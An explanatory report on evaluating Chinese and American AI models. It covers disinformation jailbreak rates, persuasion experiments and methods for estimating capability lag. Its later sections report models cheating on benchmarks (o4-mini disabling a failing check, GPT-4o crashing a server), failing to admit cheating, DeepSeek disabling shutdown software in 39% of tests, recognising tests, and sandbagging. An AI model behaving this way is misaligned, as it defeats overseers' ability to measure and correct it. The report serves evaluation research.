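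In early 2026, Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service published *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, a test of DeepSeek. The service reported that DeepSeek was fairly neutral about Estonia's return to independence in 1991 but more evasive about recent events. When asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine, DeepSeek gave an answer that was about 80% Chinese official talking points, though the question hadn't mentioned China. Questions about Chinese history would not have revealed this. The service published examples instead of scores, so readers can't tell how typical they are. It also concluded that Beijing aims to distort Western views, but a chatbot's answers are weak evidence of a government's aims.

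### The tasks in a covert campaign

Someone running a covert campaign has to find a receptive audience, invent people who seem to belong to it, write messages for them to post, reply to the responses and avoid detection. Researchers have tested models on some of these tasks separately, mostly without considering which country a model comes from.

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested whether models running on ordinary local computers could maintain a persona. Using eight personas, the models wrote short replies in English on 180 topics. They stayed in character so consistently that this could help a platform detect them. The test didn't cover long conversations, where keeping a false identity may be harder.

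*Ψ-Bench* (2026) tests tailored messaging by having models try to influence simulated people with different personalities. The test is easy to repeat, but the simulated people can't represent everyone a campaign might target, and a message that sways a language model might not sway a person.

Translation has received less attention, although it may be one of the main benefits for a foreign government. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking's general knowledge in many languages. The model scored 83.2%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 87.7%. But answering exam questions in a language is much easier than writing like a local, and native speakers would have to judge the writing.

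An AI model's replies to strangers in a live discussion are difficult to test ethically. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI agents in an online forum, where people didn't know they were arguing with software. They discontinued the experiment, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) later examined the agents' persuasive tactics.

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta et al., 2026) tested whether people, software or both together could detect bots that adapt their behaviour. It also tested the software on three collections of social media accounts. On one of these, a small language model given no examples was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Specialised detectors did better, but the collections date from 2011 to 2020, before modern AI personas existed.

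### Which models agree to help

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, tested whether models would write disinformation. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) describes automated attacks on eight models with direct requests, encoded instructions, prompts in several languages and jailbreaks. The scores are the percentage of prompts that produced a rule-breaking response.

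| Model | Developer's country | Misinformation | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | United States | 5.75% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | United States | 17% | 0.25% |
| Grok 4 Fast | United States | 34.25% | 3.75% |
| Mistral Medium | France | 47.25% | 11.78% |
| Qwen3-235B | PRC | 60.75% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | 71.25% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | PRC | 74.25% | 30.5% |
| Huihui AI model, refusals removed | Not stated | 80% | 74.5% |

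Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia write that Western models showed stronger resistance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's did, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with misinformation requests almost as often as DeepSeek-R1. A model's developer seems to have mattered at least as much as its country of origin.

The altered model's score is also odd, because 20% of the misinformation prompts failed, when a model that no longer refuses might be expected to comply nearly every time. It may have misunderstood the encoded instructions, in which case the scores reflect competence as well as willingness. The scores also don't show whether the text would convince anyone, since a clumsy lie counts as much as a skilful one. Enkrypt AI, which contributed to the study, sells AI security products and has an interest in alarming results.

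The same report describes a week-long campaign by AI agents against a heart medicine. The agents supposedly reached 85,000 people, got 347 real users to repeat their claims and raised searches for "natural heart supplements" by 35%. But the report doesn't explain how anyone ran the campaign or measured its results. Either it spread false medical advice to anxious patients on real forums, or it was a simulation and the 347 users weren't real. Until the centre explains which it was, the figures are not evidence of what such a system can do.

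### Persuasion experiments

Controlled experiments give much better evidence of whether AI can change people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues, some of whom work at UK AISI, ran four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

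Compared with the control group, ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and the AI systems by about 13. The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems only tied with debaters who had received further coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were poor at noticing false claims. A propagandist might therefore be able to invent claims without losing much persuasive effect.

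When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Changes in opinion also don't reliably predict actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI systems urge people to sign real petitions. In the larger of two studies, with 9,950 responses, a few minutes of conversation raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, though it still helped. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. Tests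 should therefore measure separately how well a model can get supporters to protest and how well it can convert opponents.

Models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven American models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. Anthropic's models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. These three studies name only American models, so a government that wanted to know how GLM-5.3 compares would probably have to run its own trial.

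### GoLaxy

The best public evidence of a Chinese system built for influence operations comes from leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained the documents, which Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* describes. GoLaxy appears to have mined social media profiles and created fake personas that adapt their messages to different audiences, using tools that included DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model. It had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures.

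Axios could not verify the documents, which were not public when it reported on them, and GoLaxy denies the claims. If they are genuine, they show that a company close to the Chinese government had combined several of these tasks in one system, but not that the system changed anyone's mind.

The dates of GoLaxy's alleged operations also limit what they show about DeepSeek. GoLaxy allegedly used its personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and against opponents of Hong Kong's 2020 security law. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so those operations must have relied on something else. A better model might make such operations cheaper or more convincing, but to tell how much R1 added, an assessor would need to know what GoLaxy used before.

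US intelligence agencies have said little about such systems in public lately. Their annual threat assessment of March 2026 gave AI much more prominence than before, but Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found no meaningful mention of AI's use in election interference or disinformation. Officials had discussed both at length in 2024. The omission doesn't show that the threat has shrunk, and classified reports may still cover it. The FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency have also cut the offices that shared information about foreign influence operations with companies. With fewer people tracking real campaigns, testers have less to compare their results with.

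### From good writing to changed minds

A model's writing can be excellent and still have no effect because nobody sees it. A campaign's messages have to get past a platform's defences, reach people who might be open to them and hold their attention. A test of the text alone measures none of this. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, across digital content, the number of people a message reaches varies far more than its persuasiveness. If one campaign's messages were twice as persuasive as another's, but the other reached ten times as many people, the less persuasive campaign would have five times the total effect.

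The persuasion experiments removed this obstacle by paying people to take part. Few people would spend 14 minutes debating policy with a stranger who contacted them online, so the 13-point effect is a poor estimate of what a campaign would achieve across a population. It is better evidence of the effect on people who do stay and talk. Private messages to a few hundred officials or activists might therefore be more dangerous than a large number of public posts.

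*IO Factory* (2026) tries to measure a campaign as a whole. It simulates a population of AI agents that read and share posts, then compares what happens with and without changes to the campaign. The comparison can help identify which stage matters most, but it depends on the agents responding as people would. A more convincing trial would recruit volunteers to use a realistic social network for several weeks, without telling them which accounts were fake. It would measure how many noticed the messages and how many changed their minds, then question them again months later.

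## Measuring how far one country's models trail another's

A government that tests a foreign model on mathematics, software and computer intrusion gets dozens of scores, but officials mostly want to know how far behind the model is. Testers usually report this as a capability lag, the time between the model's release and the earlier release of a rival model with the same measured ability. In May 2026, for example, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models.

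The size of the lag matters in Washington because some people treat it as the time the United States has to spare. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

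### Putting every model on one scale

CAISI compares models using item response theory, a method from school and psychological testing, instead of averaging each model's scores. Models have often taken different tests, and 80% on an easy test may be less impressive than 40% on a hard one. Item response theory treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and it estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together.

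In CAISI's version, model i has ability θi and task j has difficulty δj. The chance that the model solves the task is

P(model i solves task j) = σ(θi − δj), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. If the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 95% if it is three units higher.

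Since the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties aren't known in advance, CAISI estimated them for the DeepSeek report by finding the values that best fitted the successes and failures of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five subject areas, and to each benchmark within an area. Without these weights, a benchmark with hundreds of tasks would count for far more than one with 30.

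If two models have attempted the same tasks, this formula ranks them by the weighted number they solved. The difficulty estimates affect the ranking only when models have taken different tests. A new model can rank above an old one even if they share no benchmarks, because other models that took both sets of tests link their results.

CAISI converts the abilities into points on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. A difference of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

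odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. The 460-point difference gives an odds ratio of about 14. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. Dividing 9 by 14 gives DeepSeek odds of about 0.64 to 1, or a 39% chance of solving the same task. The same 460 points can mean a large or small difference in success rates, depending on how hard the task is.

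| Chance that GPT-5.5 solves a task | Chance that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.8% |

CAISI gives each of the two ratings a 28-point margin of error, so the true odds ratio could plausibly be between 11 and 18.

Gaps between whole-benchmark scores usually look smaller than this, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose GPT-5.5's odds of solving each task are 14 times DeepSeek's, and GPT-5.5 solves half of a benchmark's tasks 99% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. GPT-5.5 would score 54.5% and DeepSeek about 44%. The odds ratio calculated from those totals would be only 1.5.

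### Turning points into months

CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. For each country, it then fits a straight line to the models that were more capable than any earlier model from that country. The lines begin with OpenAI's o1, when leading models started to reason before answering. A Chinese model's lag is the number of months between the date the US line reached its score and the model's release. A quicker way to estimate the lag is to find the American model with the nearest score. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that was GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

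The lag therefore depends on how fast American models are improving as well as on how far ahead they are. If the US line rises by 50 points a month, a Chinese model released 400 points below it is eight months behind. If the line rises by 100 points a month, the same gap is a lag of only four months. The lag can shrink because American progress has sped up, even if Chinese models are no closer in ability.

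Using a general index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed-weight ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. The same 8 points therefore represented four months of progress at the pace of the leading models in early 2026, but about eight at OpenAI's pace between those two releases.

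Release dates are also an imperfect guide to when a company could first build a model. If an American company tests a finished model for months before releasing it and a Chinese company releases its model immediately, the gap between release dates will understate how far the Chinese company trails.

### The estimates so far

In July 2026, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This implies a lag of about six months overall and four in cyber ability. The same month, UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The Straits Times reports a US government estimate that GLM-5.3 trails by around four months, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months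 behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index and puts the same model six to seven months behind.

Estimates of the gap in general ability vary as much. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* (2026) puts China's best models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to match the scores of leading closed-weight models. On 3 December, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

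| Published | Source | Models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall, five domains | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January | Overall | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall, four domains | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
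| September 2026 | CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Late 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese models | Overall | 6.5 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 93 days |

### How they can all be right

Most of these figures measure slightly different things. A model can be further behind in one subject than in another, so CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind overall is compatible with UK AISI's finding that it is five months behind on short cyber tasks. UK AISI's range of four to seven months partly reflects its use of two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 matched a model from four months earlier on the short tasks, but only one from nearly seven months earlier on a simulated company network.

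The two GLM-5.3 estimates may differ only in the date from which each group counted. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Epoch had found the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed-weight models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from that date gives late March or April. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and counting back CAISI's four months from then also gives April. The estimates therefore agree if CAISI counted from the launch and Epoch from its own publication date. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April too, and Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as that model at building exploits.

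A country's lag grows by a day every day until it produces a better model, so an estimate made just after a big Chinese release will be lower than one made just before it.

Matching a model to its nearest rival is also an imprecise way to measure the lag, because leading models come out months apart. UK AISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro to Opus 4.5 on its short tasks. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, interpreted the same results as placing DeepSeek V4 Pro somewhere between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Opus 4.5, released that November. The lag is eight months if a tester measures from GPT-5 and five months if the tester measures from Opus 4.5.

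The estimates also compare different groups. Epoch and Raschka, like UK AISI, compare open-weight models with closed-weight ones rather than China with the United States. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model, 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Because Ergo is American, its lag is evidence about open-weight models but not about the gap between the two countries.

These differences make it hard to say whether the gap is closing. The best evidence that it is, at least in cyber, is that UK AISI's estimate fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven, since the same institute measured both. But the ranges overlap, and the second is based on two models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier given a gap of four to eight months for general performance, based on other groups' data, which is almost the same as the July figure. These estimates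 also don't show what caused any narrowing, such as Chinese companies training on American models' outputs.

A lag also describes the past, so a Chinese model matching a six-month-old American model today doesn't mean that China will match today's best American model six months from now. 80,000 Hours makes roughly this inference when it tells readers to expect today's most worrying American abilities from China about six months later. UK AISI was more careful when GLM-5.2 caught up with Opus 4.6. Two American models had just made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen, and it declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat them.

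### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's own technical report shows a much smaller gap than CAISI's evaluation does. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's suite, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI's scores partly support DeepSeek. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in science. Opus 4.6 led on the other five, by one point on a science test, five on fixing software faults, and 14 to 17 on hacking puzzles, rewriting programs and abstract reasoning. A developer who reported mostly mathematics and science results could therefore describe the two models as equals without falsifying any scores.

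CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance, which is a good answer to the charge that it picked tests that made DeepSeek look bad. DeepSeek can't easily say the same, since it had seen its results before publishing them. But the commitment doesn't show that the suite was a fair choice. One of CAISI's charts shows only benchmarks on which DeepSeek trailed, so the chart alone makes DeepSeek look worse than the full results do. The eight-month estimate, however, uses the whole suite, including the tests where DeepSeek did well.

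A second disagreement is over whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, and contrasts it with an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that shows a fairly constant one. The article also suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

The choice of scale could explain some of the difference. On CAISI's scale, improving from 50% to 90% on a task adds about 380 points, and improving from 90% to 99% adds slightly more. Many indexes average percentages instead, so the first improvement adds 40 to the score and the second only 9. When the leading models are already close to full marks, such an index makes their lead look smaller than CAISI's scale does. Neither scale is more correct, because the importance of an improvement depends on the task. Going from 90% to 99% cuts failures from 10% to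 1%, which matters a great deal in a task with many steps but very little in a short one that a person can check.

Later figures give little support to the idea of a widening gap. CAISI's own estimate of the lag fell from about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2. Some of that apparent improvement may be because the GLM-5.2 results leave out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek had done badly.

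CAISI's estimates don't consistently exaggerate the American lead, as they might if CAISI had a political agenda. It agreed with UK AISI about GLM-5.2's cyber ability and estimated a shorter lag for GLM-5.3 than Epoch did. In its DeepSeek report, CAISI also found that V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

### Weak points in the method

CAISI keeps some tasks private, which helps it catch models that have memorised public tests but prevents outsiders from checking all its results. DeepSeek did poorly on both private sets CAISI used, PortBench and part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. It also did poorly on CTF-Archive, which is public, so the finding that it trails doesn't depend on private tasks. But CAISI ran only a sample of the CTF-Archive tasks on DeepSeek and used item response theory to estimate the full score, which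 makes that score weaker evidence than a complete run would have been.

How to weight the five domains is a matter of judgement. Equal weights are easy to defend as neutral, but a government worried about hacking has no reason to count mathematics as much as cyber. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test among the nine that CAISI reported, so unless an older test shares that domain, it counts for as much as all the mathematics tests together. CAISI partly addresses this by calculating a separate scale for cyber, which is more useful than the overall figure for most security questions.

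A deeper objection is that one difficulty scale may not suit every kind of task. The formula assumes that a task that is hard for one model is hard for all of them, allowing for their overall ability. CAISI's results give some reason to doubt this. GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on FrontierScience (79%) and PortBench (78%), but DeepSeek scored 74% on the first and 44% on the second. A different mix of easy and hard tasks could explain part of DeepSeek's gap, but probably not all of it. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini shows the same pattern, with 74% and 41%, so the unevenness isn't peculiar to Chinese models and may be common among cheaper ones.

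CAISI chose the formula for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance". Predicting results on new tasks well would make the formula useful even if its assumptions are not exactly true, but neither the DeepSeek report nor the GLM-5.2 assessment gives figures for how well it predicts.

Another concern is that CAISI had only 35 models, many of them from the same few companies, whereas exam boards use these methods on large numbers of students. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. They found that the estimation tools able to handle large benchmarks can produce unreliable rankings when there are few models or when the models' abilities are unevenly spread. CAISI doesn't specify which tool it used, so the study doesn't prove that its rankings are wrong, but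 it is a reason to be cautious about close ones. A gap of 460 points is unlikely to disappear, but DeepSeek's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini might, since their margins of error already overlap.

Kimi K3's placement most clearly needs more data, because the testers estimated its general cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. NIST called the results preliminary. The estimate's wide margin of error accounts for there being only 41 tasks, but not for the chance that the model is unusually good or bad at building exploits compared with other kinds of hacking. Clark suspected that Moonshot AI had tuned Kimi K3 to popular benchmarks, which would make it riskier to rely on any single test. Kimi K3 also got further than GLM-5.2 in the simulated network, which supports the order of the models, but its exact lag remained uncertain.

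None of these lags accounts for price, although price can determine how a buyer or an attacker uses a model. UK AISI calculated that, on cyber tasks both models always solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. On a fixed budget, a user could complete about 45 times as many such tasks with DeepSeek V4 Pro, even though it was five months behind.

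## When a test score misleads

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones assume that test scores reflect what the models can do. A score can be too high because the model had memorized the answers or broke the test's rules, or too low because the model did not use its full ability. It can also come from too few attempts, or from a version of the model that people no longer use.

### Remembered answers

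Contamination means that a test's questions or answers were in the model's training data. A contaminated model can give the right answer without being able to work it out, so its score overstates how well it would do on a new problem. Developers train on much of the public internet, so contamination can happen by accident.

When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs, GLM-5.3 used memorized code in about 80% of the successful runs the company examined. Help Net Security reports that this code gave an early clue in some runs, but in others only supported a finding the model had already made. The model may therefore have needed the memorized code in far fewer than 80% of those runs.

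A model that has memorized the original program can compare it with the altered version in the test and look for the difference. This wouldn't help it find an unknown flaw in real software, where the original already contains the flaw. But many companies run open-source code, and familiarity with a popular program helps a real attacker, so a test that removed all familiarity would also be somewhat unrealistic.

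Disconnecting the model from the internet doesn't help, because the knowledge is in its weights. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed-weight models, so contamination doesn't automatically favour either country. Contamination distorts a comparison when one model has seen more of the test than the other, and outsiders rarely know enough about the training data to check.

The usual remedy is to use tasks that have never been public. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, recommends in its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that testers keep questions or answers private. Outsiders then can't check the results. As a compromise, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests publishing the records for a representative part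 of the test and holding back the rest.

Testers can also keep rebuilding a benchmark from recent material, which a model is less likely to have memorized in training. This may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra scored so much lower on the version of ExploitBench made from recent flaws.

### Breaking the rules of the test

A model can also reach the right answer during the test by a route the testers didn't intend. In late 2025, CAISI searched the records of its past agent tests for such cases and found two main kinds.

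Some models looked up solutions during the test. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, and many of them have walkthroughs online. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved puzzles this way three times and its o3 model once. On SWE-Bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the software that already contained the fix it was asked to write. Looking up a solution differs from contamination because a model can find material that appeared after its training ended.

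Other models passed automatic marking without doing the task properly. In CVE-Bench, the model has to attack a server through a particular flaw, but the marking program only checks whether the attack had the required effect, such as making the server stop responding. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead sent the server random data until it went down. On five of 498 software tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests without properly fixing the fault. In one case it switched off the check that was failing.

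Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, though attempts were common. Every model tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer, but none of those guesses succeeded. The successful cheating that CAISI found on Cybench and SWE-Bench Verified all came from OpenAI's models. Leaving it in the scores would have slightly exaggerated the American models' lead over DeepSeek's. But the counts are small, and some models made more attempts than others.

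CAISI couldn't read every record by hand, so it built a tool, which it describes in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. The tool gives three AI models the full record of a run, called a transcript, along with a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, and the intended solution. Each of the three rates from 1 to 10 how confident it is that the tested model cheated, and the tool flags the run if the average is at least 5. People then checked the successful cases. The tool can still miss cheating, especially by a method that nobody has thought to describe.

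Some of this behaviour was partly the testers' fault. CAISI had never forbidden models to look up Cybench walkthroughs, and its CVE-Bench rules didn't require them to use the specified flaw. It has since rewritten the rules. It now runs coding tests offline, and in cyber tests it lets models install software but visit only approved websites. Z.ai took similar precautions when it tested GLM-5.3 on CyberGym. According to *GLM-5.3*, the company removed the programs' version histories and limited which websites the model could reach.

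When a model cheats often, the way testers count the cheating can determine its score. METR (2026), a research non-profit, measures software tasks by how long they take a human and estimates the length of task a model can complete, succeeding half the time. It detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
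|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Counting these runs as failures probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes most of the evidence on long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

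Testers can't rely on a model to tell them whether it cheated. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that models didn't reliably admit to cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* notes that the study covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4 cheated or tried to in 14.1% of cases. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often, so UK AISI thinks the details of a model's training affect cheating more than its ability does.

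UK AISI also has people review transcripts for all its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, cheating hasn't inflated any of them. This is reassuring only about the kinds of cheating a reviewer would recognise.

UK AISI's study included no Chinese models. In a separate test, Irregular found that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, also cheated. Irregular told it not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so word for word and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular gave no rate that would allow a comparison with American models.

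A cyber assessment should still report cheating, because a criminal who wants a server offline doesn't care whether the model used the intended flaw. GPT-4o's cheating is poor evidence that it can exploit that flaw but decent evidence that it can disrupt a weakly protected server, so testers should report the two abilities separately.

### Recognising the test

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests of how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 behaves as an agent. When the model was warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when it was also told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so it might behave differently in normal use (The Straits Times, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*).

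A model that suspects it is being tested may follow the rules more carefully than it would for a real user, which would make 39% too low, or it may treat the situation as a story with nothing real at stake, which would make the figure too high.

Chinese models seem to have become much better at recognising tests during 2026. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that they went from almost never doing so to nearly matching American models within a few months, according to the South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. Neo used fictional scenarios that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. On its measure of test awareness, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 39%.

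The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes the 60% as cases in which Kimi K2.6 both recognised the test and adjusted its response. A model can also recognise a test without adjusting its response. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, testers can run the same scenario with and without the clues that it is a test and compare the results. When UK AISI did something similar in its replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the model's behaviour didn't change.

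Removing the clues that reveal a test is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI put an agent in an isolated test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still named the institute and identified one of the human operators. NAAIMES warns that a model may also recognise a test without saying so.

Capability tests are less exposed to this problem, because a model that recognises a test still has to answer the questions correctly to score well. But it can do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would then be too low, and an assessor could wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

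The most useful experiment on this is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from UK AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI. One team prepared ten models, training some of them to underperform, and another team tried to identify those models. Better prompts didn't reliably reveal the hidden ability, but further training did, even with only one correct demonstration of the task.

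The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model was holding back. But the higher score is the better estimate of what the model can do, whether or not it was holding back. Testers who have the weights can do this training themselves, so in this respect an open-weight Chinese model is easier to assess than a closed-weight American one.

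Taylor and colleagues point out that ten models and one detection team are too few to estimate how often sandbagging would go unnoticed. They also used only tests with clear correct answers, so the method is less proven for long, open-ended tasks. Researchers had built the underperformance into these models, and there is less evidence that models do it unprompted. *White Box Control at UK AISI* describes a search of the institute's past test runs that found no overt signs of sandbagging, though some models recognised the test and some avoided a task without openly refusing.

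### Too few attempts

Chance can mislead testers even when a model performs at full ability and follows the rules. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and built a full exploit for none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Neither result gives the model's true success rate, the share of attempts that would succeed if testers repeated the test indefinitely.

If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is

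P(no successes) = (1 − p)^n

If Kimi K3's true success rate were 8.6%, the chance of it failing all 41 attempts would be 0.914^41, or about 2.5%. A 95% interval normally excludes rates that would produce a result at least this extreme less than 2.5% of the time, so Kimi K3's interval runs from zero to about 9%. For one success in ten attempts, the same method gives an interval from 0.3% to 45%.

| Result | 95% interval | What an analyst can say | What an analyst can't say |
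|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3: 1 of 10 on The Last Ones | 0.3% to 45% | It can complete this attack without help | It succeeds about one time in ten |
| Kimi K3: 0 of 41 full exploits | 0% to 9% | It seldom or never builds a full exploit in this test | It can't build one |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 on The Last Ones | 26% to 88% | It completes this attack fairly often | It succeeds more often than it fails |

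The first of these intervals is wide enough to change what the result means for an attacker. Two attempts give a better-than-even chance of success if the true rate is 45%, but an attacker needs more than 200 attempts for the same chance if it is 0.3%.

Small samples can still be enough to compare two models when the difference is large. The most capable American models built full exploits for an average of 49% of the flaws. Even if Kimi K3's true rate were 9%, it would be far behind. The comparison on The Last Ones is less certain. If Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview were equally good, results as uneven as one success in ten attempts and six in ten would come up about 6% of the time.

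These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is rarely true in a benchmark. All 41 flaws are in the same piece of software, V8, so a model that lacks one technique may fail on many of them. If the 41 flaws amounted to only ten distinct problems, the upper limit would be 31% instead of 9%.

The ten attempts on The Last Ones, by contrast, were all made on a single network. An analyst can learn something from them about that network, but very little about how much results would vary between networks.

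UK AISI allows for some of this when it estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete. It draws a random selection of its tasks, then a random selection of the runs on each, and recalculates the estimate. It does this 1,000 times to see how much the estimate depends on which tasks it happened to use. But this can't make up for having too few long tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and a different six might be noticeably easier or harder for AI models.

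Running more attempts makes a score more precise, but it costs money. If Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones were 10%, measuring it to within five percentage points either way would take about 140 attempts. UK AISI estimated that a full run with GLM-5.2 costs $46. At that price, 140 attempts would cost over $6,000 and still cover only one network. For most purposes, the money would be better spent on building another network.

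### Results that expire

A test result applies only to the version tested, and developers often change a model without changing its name. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, but it hadn't completed UK AISI's other range, Cooling Tower. A month later, UK AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

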